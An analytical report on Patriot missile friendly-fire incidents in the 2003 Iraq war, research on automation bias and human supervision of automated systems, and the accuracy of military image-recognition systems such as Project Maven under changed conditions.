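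The British board says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says less than ten seconds. They may be timing different parts of the engagement. The difference matters because the board believed that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. Waiting a few seconds would have been much easier with a minute to decide, though still frightening for a crew who thought a missile was coming at them.

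According to the British account, the crew decided to fire. Their approval was a weak safeguard because almost all their information came from the Patriot system.

### False tracks and an attack on a Patriot battery

On 25 March the pilot of a US Air Force F-16 received a warning that a radar was targeting the aircraft. The pilot believed the radar belonged to an Iraqi missile system, fired at it and hit a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

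Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, was with the battery at the time. In the weeks before the invasion, he had often seen false missile tracks on Patriot screens in Kuwait. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) describes soldiers watching what appeared to be a missile from Iraq when a Raytheon employee burst in and yelled "Don't shoot!" The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. A Patriot battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but according to an internal Army report, nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce the tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them.

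The probable cause was interference between radars. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) explains that when Patriot radars tracked the same aircraft from close together, their pulses could create a false ballistic missile track. MIT physicist Theodore Postol suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries were picking up one another's signals. A radar that treated another's pulse as its own would calculate the wrong distance, much as the Thule radar did with the moon in 1960. The Army had not trained with so many batteries so close together.

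### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted each target checked again before Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews switch the launchers to standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched them back to ready. This gave a person control over every shot as long as everyone remembered that switching a launcher to ready would make it fire if the computer already had a missile track.

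On the night of 2 April, Navy Lieutenant Nathan White and another F/A-18 pilot were flying back to their aircraft carrier from a mission near Karbala. Intelligence officers had predicted chemical weapons attacks in the area. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened next, based on a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported it and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself.

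The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The reports should have raised their confidence much less, because the two batteries used the same kind of radar and the same software. If nearby radars caused the false track, adding another Patriot could make both a false track and an apparent confirmation of it more likely.

According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare for a shot, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired two PAC-3 missiles, a new type that destroys its target by hitting it directly, at the false track. When their seekers switched on, there was no ballistic missile, but White's aircraft was nearby, and the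 missiles hit it.

Central Command instead said that the operators had mistaken White's aircraft itself for a missile. Postol's analysis indicates that the interceptors made large course corrections to reach the aircraft, which supports Hawley's account. Both accounts may be partly right, since radar pulses reflected from the F/A-18 could have produced the false track. It is hard to be sure because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working.

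It is also unclear exactly what the centre ordered. The Washington Post reports that it ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reformatted copy of a news story, quotes Central Command as saying that the centre broke procedures by ordering the battery "to launch status". That wording fits Hawley's account better.

Riggs's unnamed Army sources say that a tab on the operators' console displayed flight data that would have shown whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The missiles launched before anyone could look at it. About 100 miles to the south, the other F/A-18 had also appeared as a ballistic missile on another battery's screen. That crew received an order to launch, but its officers waited to examine the data, and the aircraft returned safely.

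The next day, the battery that had shot down White's aircraft saw 15 missile tracks at once and lost contact with the command centre. Its officers had authority to fire but no longer trusted the system, so they did not shoot. If these accounts are accurate, people using the same equipment could reject false tracks when they had more time or more reason to doubt the computer. But the second battery judged well partly because it was further from the front, and the first battery learned to distrust the computer only after killing a pilot.

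### Rare errors and 41,000 sorties

From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board examined Patriot's performance in the war. The United States had deployed up to 40 fire units and its allies another 22, mainly to stop ballistic missiles. Patriot fired at all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it protected. Other sensors confirmed eight of the intercepts, and the Board judged the ninth a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths, and the Board called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success".

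The Board was much harsher about the rest of the system. Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft could not reliably share or match their tracks, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Operators had learned to trust the software, and the procedures were largely automatic. That approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but not a war with few enemy missiles among some 41,000 coalition aircraft flights.

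If each of 41,000 sorties has a probability p of ending in a mistaken shootdown, the expected number of shootdowns is 41,000 × p. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^41,000.

| Risk per sortie | Expected shootdowns | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 98% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 34% |
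| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.041 | 4% |

Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in every 20,500. A test of a few hundred flights would probably not have revealed the problem, but at that rate at least one shootdown was likely over the whole campaign.

Each sortie could also pass several batteries, and each battery could make a mistake. The Board estimated that there were millions of possible sightings. If each of 60 fire units had seen every sortie once, there would have been 2.46 million sightings. At one fatal error per million sightings, that would lead to about 2.5 shootdowns.

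The risks were not equal or independent. An aircraft with failed IFF, or one in view of several neighbouring radars, was in far more danger than most. This makes the last column of the table less reliable, though the expected number of losses is unchanged if p is the average risk. Finding the few aircraft at high risk may also be an easier remedy than making the software more accurate for every flight. After the accident, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that controllers check every aircraft's IFF after take-off, which would probably have revealed the Tornado's fault.

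Hawley counts engagements instead of sorties. Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. *Machine Failing* also includes the F-16 incident, which makes three in 12, or 25%. Hawley's figure is a better measure of Patriot's errors because the F-16 fired at the battery. The 18% combines very different results for two types of target. Patriot's classification was correct in nine of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles, but wrong in the only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile, which was the Tornado.

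The Board's praise and Hawley's criticism are compatible, because Patriot was good at hitting the missiles it engaged but much worse at avoiding friendly aircraft. The intercepts may have saved many lives, since Army commanders credited the first intercept with protecting 4,000 soldiers. But the Board conceded that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. Iraq also fired at least 14 missiles that Patriot did not engage, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. Four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch, but the Army gave no official explanation for the other nine.

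### Blame for the shootdowns

An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was unfair. The board knew the track was false and could pick out the evidence for that, while the director had only seconds to act and other operators seemed to confirm the track. The crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do.

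The Army blamed individuals, but its board also criticised the "rote drills" in Patriot training and thought the system too lethal for crews with so little preparation. Central Command punished nobody for either loss. Still, the general in charge of the air-defence school first asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant, which assumed that inattention was the problem. The laboratory replied that the problem had begun years earlier, with decisions by software engineers, testers, trainers and commanders.

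The British board of inquiry reached a similar view after investigating a single accident. It listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and its crew. Caplin (2004), a defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". In American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), by contrast, US officials blame the misidentification on the failure of the Tornado's IFF. The board accepted that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot. But some IFF sets will always fail in a large war, so a safe system cannot depend on all of them working.

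Ding puts most of the blame on how the Army bought its software. Engineers set the requirements at the start, and soldiers tried the software only near the end, when it was too late to change the basic design. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have reduced the danger much, since they would still have had little time or information. This argument is convincing for the Tornado, because the Patriot crew that shot it down had no second source to consult. It is less convincing for the F/A-18, because flight data was available on the console, and officers at another battery used it to save the second aircraft.

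After White's death, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Any shot now needed the Air Force's specific approval, which could take longer than a ballistic missile's flight allowed. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at.

The Army later revised the software, added oversight of firing decisions, and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not make the training much longer. When the Army tested the new software with soldiers at the controls, simulated friendly-fire incidents were still, in Hawley's words, "all-too-frequent". In 2017 he reported that they continued to occur in tests, especially when events departed from the script and operators met situations they had not trained for.

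## Why people supervising automation miss its errors

In 2004, Hawley and his colleagues attributed the Patriot crews' trust in their computers to what they called "undisciplined automation". Designers had automated the tasks they could and expected operators to "take care of" the rest. Nobody had worked out what those remaining tasks were, or whether people could do them.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had described the same mistake two decades earlier.

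### The tasks that automation leaves

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible, but the operators must still do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. That usually includes taking over when something goes wrong.

Automation also removes the practice that operators need to take over well. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so someone who has only watched a plant for months may handle it like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and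 that the next generation would not have that experience. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they would get the least practice.

Bainbridge also saw a logical problem with supervision, which she called "an impossible task". Companies install a computer because it can make some decisions faster and more accurately than a person, and then ask a person to check those decisions. The person can't repeat the computer's work in time, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

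That seems right when the person has only the computer's data, but someone with outside knowledge can notice a wrong answer without repeating the calculation. *Ironies of Automation* also contains mostly argument and few measurements, and plant operators often have minutes to react, while a Patriot crew has seconds. Still, Bainbridge anticipated the problem with the Patriot crews' rote drills well. She thought it "ironic to train operators in following instructions" and then rely on them to supply intelligence when the instructions didn't cover a situation.

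### Vigilance and situation awareness

Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention when very little happens. Citing experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

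An operator can be alert and still not understand the situation. Human-factors researchers use the term situation awareness for perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. This awareness takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who must suddenly take over from a computer does not have that time. The tactical director who ordered Patriot launchers to ready status in 2003 was paying close attention to the supposed missile but did not have in mind that the batteries were in automatic mode.

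Automation can also hide a developing fault. If a valve starts to leak, for example, the readings may not change until the computer can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but the Patriot battery at Dhahran failed without any sign on its screen.

### Two forms of automation bias

The two forms of automation bias are errors of commission (acting on a wrong recommendation) and errors of omission (failing to act because no alert came). The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both in a simple flight simulation, described in her report for NASA, *Automation*.

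In one experiment, eighty students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

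| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Boredom cannot explain the gap, because both groups did the same tasks for the same time and something happened about every 40 seconds. Nor can a belief that the aid was infallible, because students on average estimated its reliability at a little over 81% when it was actually 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

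The aid still helped overall. It led to about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. But this comparison counts every mistake equally. If each extra mistake had mattered twice as much as an ordinary one, the aid would have done more harm than good. In air defence, the mistakes an aid causes and the ones it prevents can both be fatal, so an average score is little help in judging whether the aid is worth having.

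Professionals make these errors too, even though they may care more about the task than students taking part for course credit. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in simulated flights. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. Witnesses from the Vincennes similarly recalled an altitude that the airliner reached only after the missile hit it.

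### Advice on missiles and aircraft

The US Navy designed the Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile so that an operator could redirect it in flight, and expected to launch as many as 128 in one strike. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether software should recommend which missile to send to a newly discovered target. After 90 minutes of training, 64 engineering students each chose missiles from a printed table, once with symbols that ranked three possible missiles and once without. For half of the students, the algorithm's first choice was wrong because of intelligence it could not take into account.

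The ranking made the students faster, but it did not significantly change how many chose correctly. Students who had the ranking did significantly worse when its first choice was wrong than when it was right. This may not be due to bias, because the students with the wrong ranking also had an extra fact to consider, which may have made their problem harder anyway. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test does not establish cause and effect, but they left the ranking out of their next prototype. Its software would find every missile with enough fuel and the right warhead, and the operator would choose among them unaided.

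Time pressure seems to make people use the computer more, though not always. In a later experiment on planning Tomahawk strikes, people used the automation significantly more often when time was short, without clearly changing how they solved the problem (Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*). By contrast, Bainbridge quotes an older observation by Sinaiko that operators let a computer assign most of the work when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy. Both studies concern how much people used the computer, not how many of its errors they caught.

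Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft with partly or fully hidden markings was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then got advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and randomized whether the advice was right.

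People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, but this figure understates the advice's influence. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, so it would have agreed with a person's first answer about half the time, leaving no reason to switch. People therefore probably switched in nearly half of the rounds where the advice disagreed with them.

How often they switched depended partly on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for people with some, and fell to 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI until they learn enough to be aware of its limits.

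The pattern is plausible, but the differences are small, and switching answers does not necessarily show bias. In five practice rounds with no time limit, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who were that unsure had good reason to listen to an adviser. A smaller comparison by Horowitz and Kahn gives better evidence about judgement. It covers people who did badly in practice and counts only their switches from wrong to right answers or the reverse. The share of these switches that corrected a wrong answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people tell good advice from bad, although people who know more about AI may also differ in other ways.

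Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised how often people switched by less than two percentage points, with a larger effect on people who already trusted AI. The description couldn't have helped anyone spot a particular error, because the wording was the same whether the advice was right or wrong. A confidence figure for each case might help more, but only if the figure is usually lower when the system is wrong.

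### Distrust after false alarms

People also reject automation that works. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual control. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust a system more once it has failed, even if it is normally very reliable.

Researchers distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, doing nothing while it is silent. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), which used a simulated drone task, reports that false alarms and missed events do not have symmetrical effects, although frequent false alarms would be expected to weaken compliance and missed events to weaken reliance. It has been unclear whether the asymmetry arises because one type of error is easier to notice or because it damages trust more.

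Ignoring an unreliable alarm can be quite rational. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, M the harm from ignoring a real one, and F the harm from responding to a false one. Responding is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

If only 1% of alarms are real, responding makes sense only when the harm from missing a real threat (M) is more than 99 times the harm from responding to a false alarm (F). A crew that can respond only by firing at what may be an airliner might reasonably hold back. If the crew can call someone first, F is very small and almost any alarm is worth answering. NORAD's officers could take more than 2,000 routine alarms seriously in six months because their first response was to talk to one another.

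Dismissing an alarm without looking at the evidence for it is dangerous. In April 2003, a Patriot battery held its fire against 15 tracks at once. It had good reason to distrust them, but if one had been a real missile, the battery would have let it through.

### Which remedies have support

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several ways to make people check the aid. Forty-eight students worked alone and another 96 worked in pairs, and each student received one of three kinds of training.

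| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
| --- | --- |
| Told that they could check the aid | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check it | 3.31 |
| Taught about both forms of automation bias and told to check | 2.59 |

Only the lesson about automation bias made a significant difference. It reduced errors of commission by about a third but did not reduce errors of omission, probably because a missing alert, unlike a wrong instruction, gives people nothing to be suspicious of. With 32 individuals or pairs in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from ordering people to check.

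Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction did not help, and neither did adding a second crew member. If two people each missed 30% of unannounced events independently, both would miss the same event only 9% of the time. An improvement that large would have been obvious in Skitka's results. The second person also had multiplication problems to do, so a partner whose only job is to watch might still help. But the experiment is good evidence against assuming that two busy people will catch each other's mistakes.

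Explaining automation bias to operators does not give them practice with failures. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to get that practice by training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Bainbridge supported simulator training, but pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted operators to practise general problem-solving. She also warned against making the real system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it.

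Other researchers propose checking whether operators are ready before they use a system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends qualification standards for how well users understand a system, but notes that an interface can bias even highly trained pilots. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, would make operators' training and trust part of the decision to field a military AI system. Neither paper measures how many more errors qualified operators would catch.

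Reviewers could also make their own assessment before seeing the computer's. All of Horowitz and Kahn's participants did this, so the study has no comparison group that didn't. They still gave way in perhaps half of the disagreements, which suggests that the protection is limited. Making a separate assessment also takes effort. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

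A more drastic option is to show people the evidence and withhold the recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain cite a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with icing. Pilots given accurate advice performed better than those given none, and pilots given wrong advice performed worse. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless the advice is perfectly reliable, a display should show the aircraft's condition rather than tell the pilot what to do. Showing the evidence next to a recommendation is a much weaker remedy. Skitka's students had perfectly accurate gauges on the same screen but still followed most of the wrong instructions.

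Withholding automated advice deprives people of help when the advice is right, and people also make serious mistakes on their own. In IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, gives the example of American pilots who shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, during Operation Provide Comfort.

There is less direct evidence for limiting the number of cases per reviewer. In an experiment on supervising several drones, Cummings and Mitchell found that when the workload was low, operators' strategies changed little as the level of automated support increased. This is a reason to keep workloads low, but it does not establish how many cases are too many. People given more time also may not use it to check. Skitka's students had ten seconds to respond to each gauge and needed only a glance to see that an instruction was wrong. A target analyst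 who has to compare photographs and records needs far longer, so a limit on cases may be necessary but not sufficient for a real check.

Another common suggestion is to hold people accountable. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful people.

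Supervisors can at least find out whether reviewers are checking. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest watching for unusual patterns in how operators accept advice. For example, if a system is right 94% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that 100 recommendations are all correct is about 0.2%, so a reviewer who approves all 100 has almost certainly approved a wrong one. Supervisors cannot tell from the pattern which approval was wrong, and a reviewer who knows about the test could pass it by rejecting a few cases at random.

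## Image recognisers and language models outside their training conditions, 2013 to 2026

Trained image recognisers attach a confidence figure to their answers. A supervisor would catch more errors if this figure dropped whenever an answer was likely to be wrong. Engineers can make it fairly reliable for images like those the recogniser was trained on, but on other images it can be badly wrong, often when the recogniser's accuracy has also fallen.

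### Learning from examples

Engineers wrote the rules that Phalanx and Patriot use to classify objects, so someone with the documents can check them. A learned recogniser gets its rules from training instead. It is usually a neural network, a long calculation that uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the pixels of an image into a score for each class of object, such as tank or truck. During training, a program runs a labelled image through the network, compares the scores with the correct label, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over thousands of images until the network gives the right label most of the time.

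The network will use any pattern that helps to predict the labels, whether or not the pattern relates to the object. If most of the tanks in the examples stand on sand, the network can treat sand as evidence of a tank. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US Military Academy, compares the process to a small child learning to recognise makes of car. It adds that algorithms can find objects on a larger scale than people can, but not necessarily more accurately.

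People have to supply the labels, which is slow work. *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, describes the Pentagon's effort, begun in 2017, to find objects in drone video and later in satellite images. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book, a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's first labellers were military volunteers, some so frustrated that they scrawled expletives on the pictures.

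Engineers measure a network's accuracy by testing it on labelled images they kept out of training. The test images usually come from the same cameras, places and seasons as the training images. A score of 95% therefore means the network will probably get 95% right on similar images, but it is a poor guide to accuracy on other images.

### What can change between training and use

Let x be an image and y its correct label. The training examples come from a probability distribution P_train(x, y), which describes how often each image occurs together with each label. Distribution shift means that the distribution in use is different:

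P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

It helps to split the distribution into parts, which can be done in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of a label given an image, and P(x | y) is the probability of an image given a label. The remedy depends on which part changes, and that can differ from case to case.

Sometimes the inputs a system receives differ from its training data, but the correct label for any given input stays the same (P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not). Imaging radar, for example, shows a vehicle together with the shadow it casts in the radar beam. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) points out that the shadows shrink when the radar looks down more steeply. A network that relied on the shape of a tank's shadow may no longer recognise the same tank from the new angle. The usual remedy is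 to train on images from that angle.

A base-rate shift occurs when P(y), the frequency of each kind of object, changes but each kind looks the same as before. Suppose half the vehicles in the training images were missile launchers, but only one vehicle in 100 is a launcher where the army uses the system. By Bayes' rule, an answer of "launcher" that was 90% likely to be correct in training is now only about 8% likely to be correct. Engineers who know the new base rate can correct for this without retraining the system.

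The relation between input and label, P(y | x), can change even when the inputs look the same. If an army captures enemy tanks and uses them, an image that used to mean "hostile" may now be of a tank with a friendly crew. Sharper cameras cannot fix this, because the image no longer shows which side the tank is on, and someone has to tell the system that the tanks were captured.

### High confidence in an unknown object

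Many recognisers turn their scores into confidence figures with a formula called softmax. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. With three classes, the confidence that an object is a launcher is

P(launcher) = e^(launcher score) / (e^(launcher score) + e^(truck score) + e^(tank score))

A hypothetical network can label an image only as a launcher, a truck or a tank. One image shows a real launcher, and another shows a piece of farm machinery that resembles none of the three but looks slightly more like a launcher than like a truck or tank.

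| Object in the image | Launcher score | Truck score | Tank score | Confidence in "launcher" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile launcher | 12 | 9 | 8 | 94% |
| Farm machinery | −2 | −5 | −6 | 94% |

The scores for the farm machinery are all very low, but the confidence is the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The three percentages must also add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for the object being something else. The 94% is the model's estimate of the chance that the object is a launcher if it is one of the three, but an operator could easily read it as the chance that a launcher is there.

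An "other" class helps if the training images include enough of the objects the network will have to process, which is hard to arrange for objects nobody expected. Some detectors avoid softmax and score each class separately, so every score can be low, but the network can still give a high score to the wrong thing. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, found that detectors with only one class, drones, still reported aircraft as drones.

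### The Air Force test and Maven's accuracy

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recogniser, and Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had performed well at finding one surface-to-surface missile viewed at a slant. Engineers then tested it on finding several missiles, using data from a different sensor with a view from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25% of the time, although its own confidence figure was 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the people who had fed it the wrong training data.

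The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the viewing angle, so Simpson's account doesn't show how much the angle mattered. The test is still often retold as a lesson about viewing angles. Defense One understates the change by calling it a "subtle tweak". Simpson was describing an experiment rather than a system in service, although Air Force Times reported in 2026 that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions". The gap between the program's 25% accuracy and its 90% confidence is still the most useful finding. An operator who saw only low accuracy might have learned to ignore the program, but the confidence figure was a reason to believe it.

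Maven is better evidence of how systems perform in use, because soldiers have used it in several wars. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reported that Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

Manson's book and interviews explain some of the reasons. The first algorithms were sent to Somalia in 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of the book, reports that more than half of their detections were wrong. They labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan the next year they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Retraining raised the success rate in Afghanistan to 70%, but the same models had a success rate of only 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against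 green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

In Ukraine in 2022, Maven's algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Maven team gathered satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its contractors retrain the algorithms. The scores then recovered. The team also cut the number of algorithms for use in Ukraine from more than 1,500 to about two dozen. As Manson told The Wire China, this work took time, and an army most wants fast targeting in the opening days of a war.

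Percentages like these are hard to interpret, since "accuracy" can mean the share of real objects that a system finds or the share of its reports that are right. A count of false reports is more concrete. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still producing ten false detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, a sector of 1,000 square kilometres would contain 10,000 false detections, and an analyst who needed ten seconds to dismiss each one would take nearly 28 hours.

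The comparison with people is also uncertain. Manson says that Maven's developers struggled to judge their algorithms because they had no baseline for human performance. On one drone video, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the target area, while Maven took less than one. During a raid in Somalia, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. People and algorithms seem to miss different things, so an analyst who uses Maven may do better than either alone, provided that the analyst checks its detections. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has run much of Maven, lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance among the objectives Maven has helped with. It gives no figures, and the 2024 data suggest the opposite.

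### How far the gap has closed

The clearest recent measurement comes from civilian images. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues trained a modern detector to find vehicles in thermal images from drones. They trained it on three collections of images and tested it on two unfamiliar ones, Kust4K and VTUAV. Kust4K has similar views to the training images, but VTUAV comes from drones flying only 5 to 20 metres up, so the vehicles look much larger.

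The detector's score runs from 0 to 100 and rises when the detector finds more vehicles, reports fewer false ones and places its outlines more accurately. It scored 63.3 on familiar images. Eker and colleagues then added different kinds of images from the unfamiliar places to the training set.

| Added to the training images | Score on Kust4K | Score on VTUAV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50.8 | 25.6 |
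| Local colour photographs, turned grey | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Best artificial thermal images made from the photographs | 60.1 | 40.6 |
| Best mixture of grey and artificial images | 62.4 | 41.6 |
| Real local thermal images | 67.5 | 52.3 |

Some collections are harder than others, so the fairest measure of the effect of unfamiliar conditions is the difference between the first and last rows. Those conditions lowered the detector's score by about 17 points on Kust4K and 27 on VTUAV. The best mixtures recovered about 70% and 60% of the loss, respectively. Much of this recovery came from turning photographs grey, which taught the detector what the place looked like from above but nothing about heat.

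This is progress, but the method needs ordinary photographs of the place, with the vehicles already labelled. It is also limited because a photograph doesn't show whether an engine is warm. One of the image generators shifted some vehicles as it redrew the scene, so the labels no longer lined up with them, and the detector's score fell by 4.5 points on both collections.

Lenhard and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, found a larger problem with detecting small drones in thermal images. They trained seven detectors of different sizes and designs on one large collection of images, and the scores ranged only from 65 to 76, on a measure more lenient about outlines than Eker's. When they trained one design on five different sets of images, its scores on the same test ranged from 13 to 75. Better training data would therefore help more than a bigger network.

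Every detector missed more than 40% of the drones, even on test images from the collection it had trained on. One detector missed 12% of drones over water and 22% against the sky, but 64% in front of buildings, although buildings had appeared in 43% of its training images. When a drone was about as warm as its background, the miss rate rose from 38% to 65%.

Performance also depended on the camera. Two cameras had filmed the same flights. On the second camera's images, a detector trained on the first camera's images did almost as well as one trained on the second's. On the first camera's images, a detector trained on the second's scored 46, compared with 69 for one trained on the first's. The detector sometimes mistook characters that the camera printed on the screen for drones. In another case, it lost a drone in plain view when the camera automatically adjusted its contrast.

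Detectors sometimes work well in new conditions. One trained on the largest and most varied collection scored 73 on a second collection, higher than the 69 scored by a detector trained on that second collection's own images. But the same detector missed 99.9% of the drones in a third collection, whose images were filmed from the air and show temperature in false colours. *Brittle by Design?* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry in a different kind of system. A program that had learned to coordinate firefighting aircraft on an easy simulated fire did no better than random choices on a harder one, while a program trained on the harder fire kept most of its advantage on the easier one.

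Unlike the Air Force test, *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) compared artificial images of identical scenes in clear and bad weather, so that only the weather changed. Snow lowered drone detectors' scores by 8 to 12 points, rain lowered them moderately, and falling leaves had little effect. Most of the added errors were missed drones rather than false alarms. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which training on bad-weather images generally worked better than cleaning up the images before detection.

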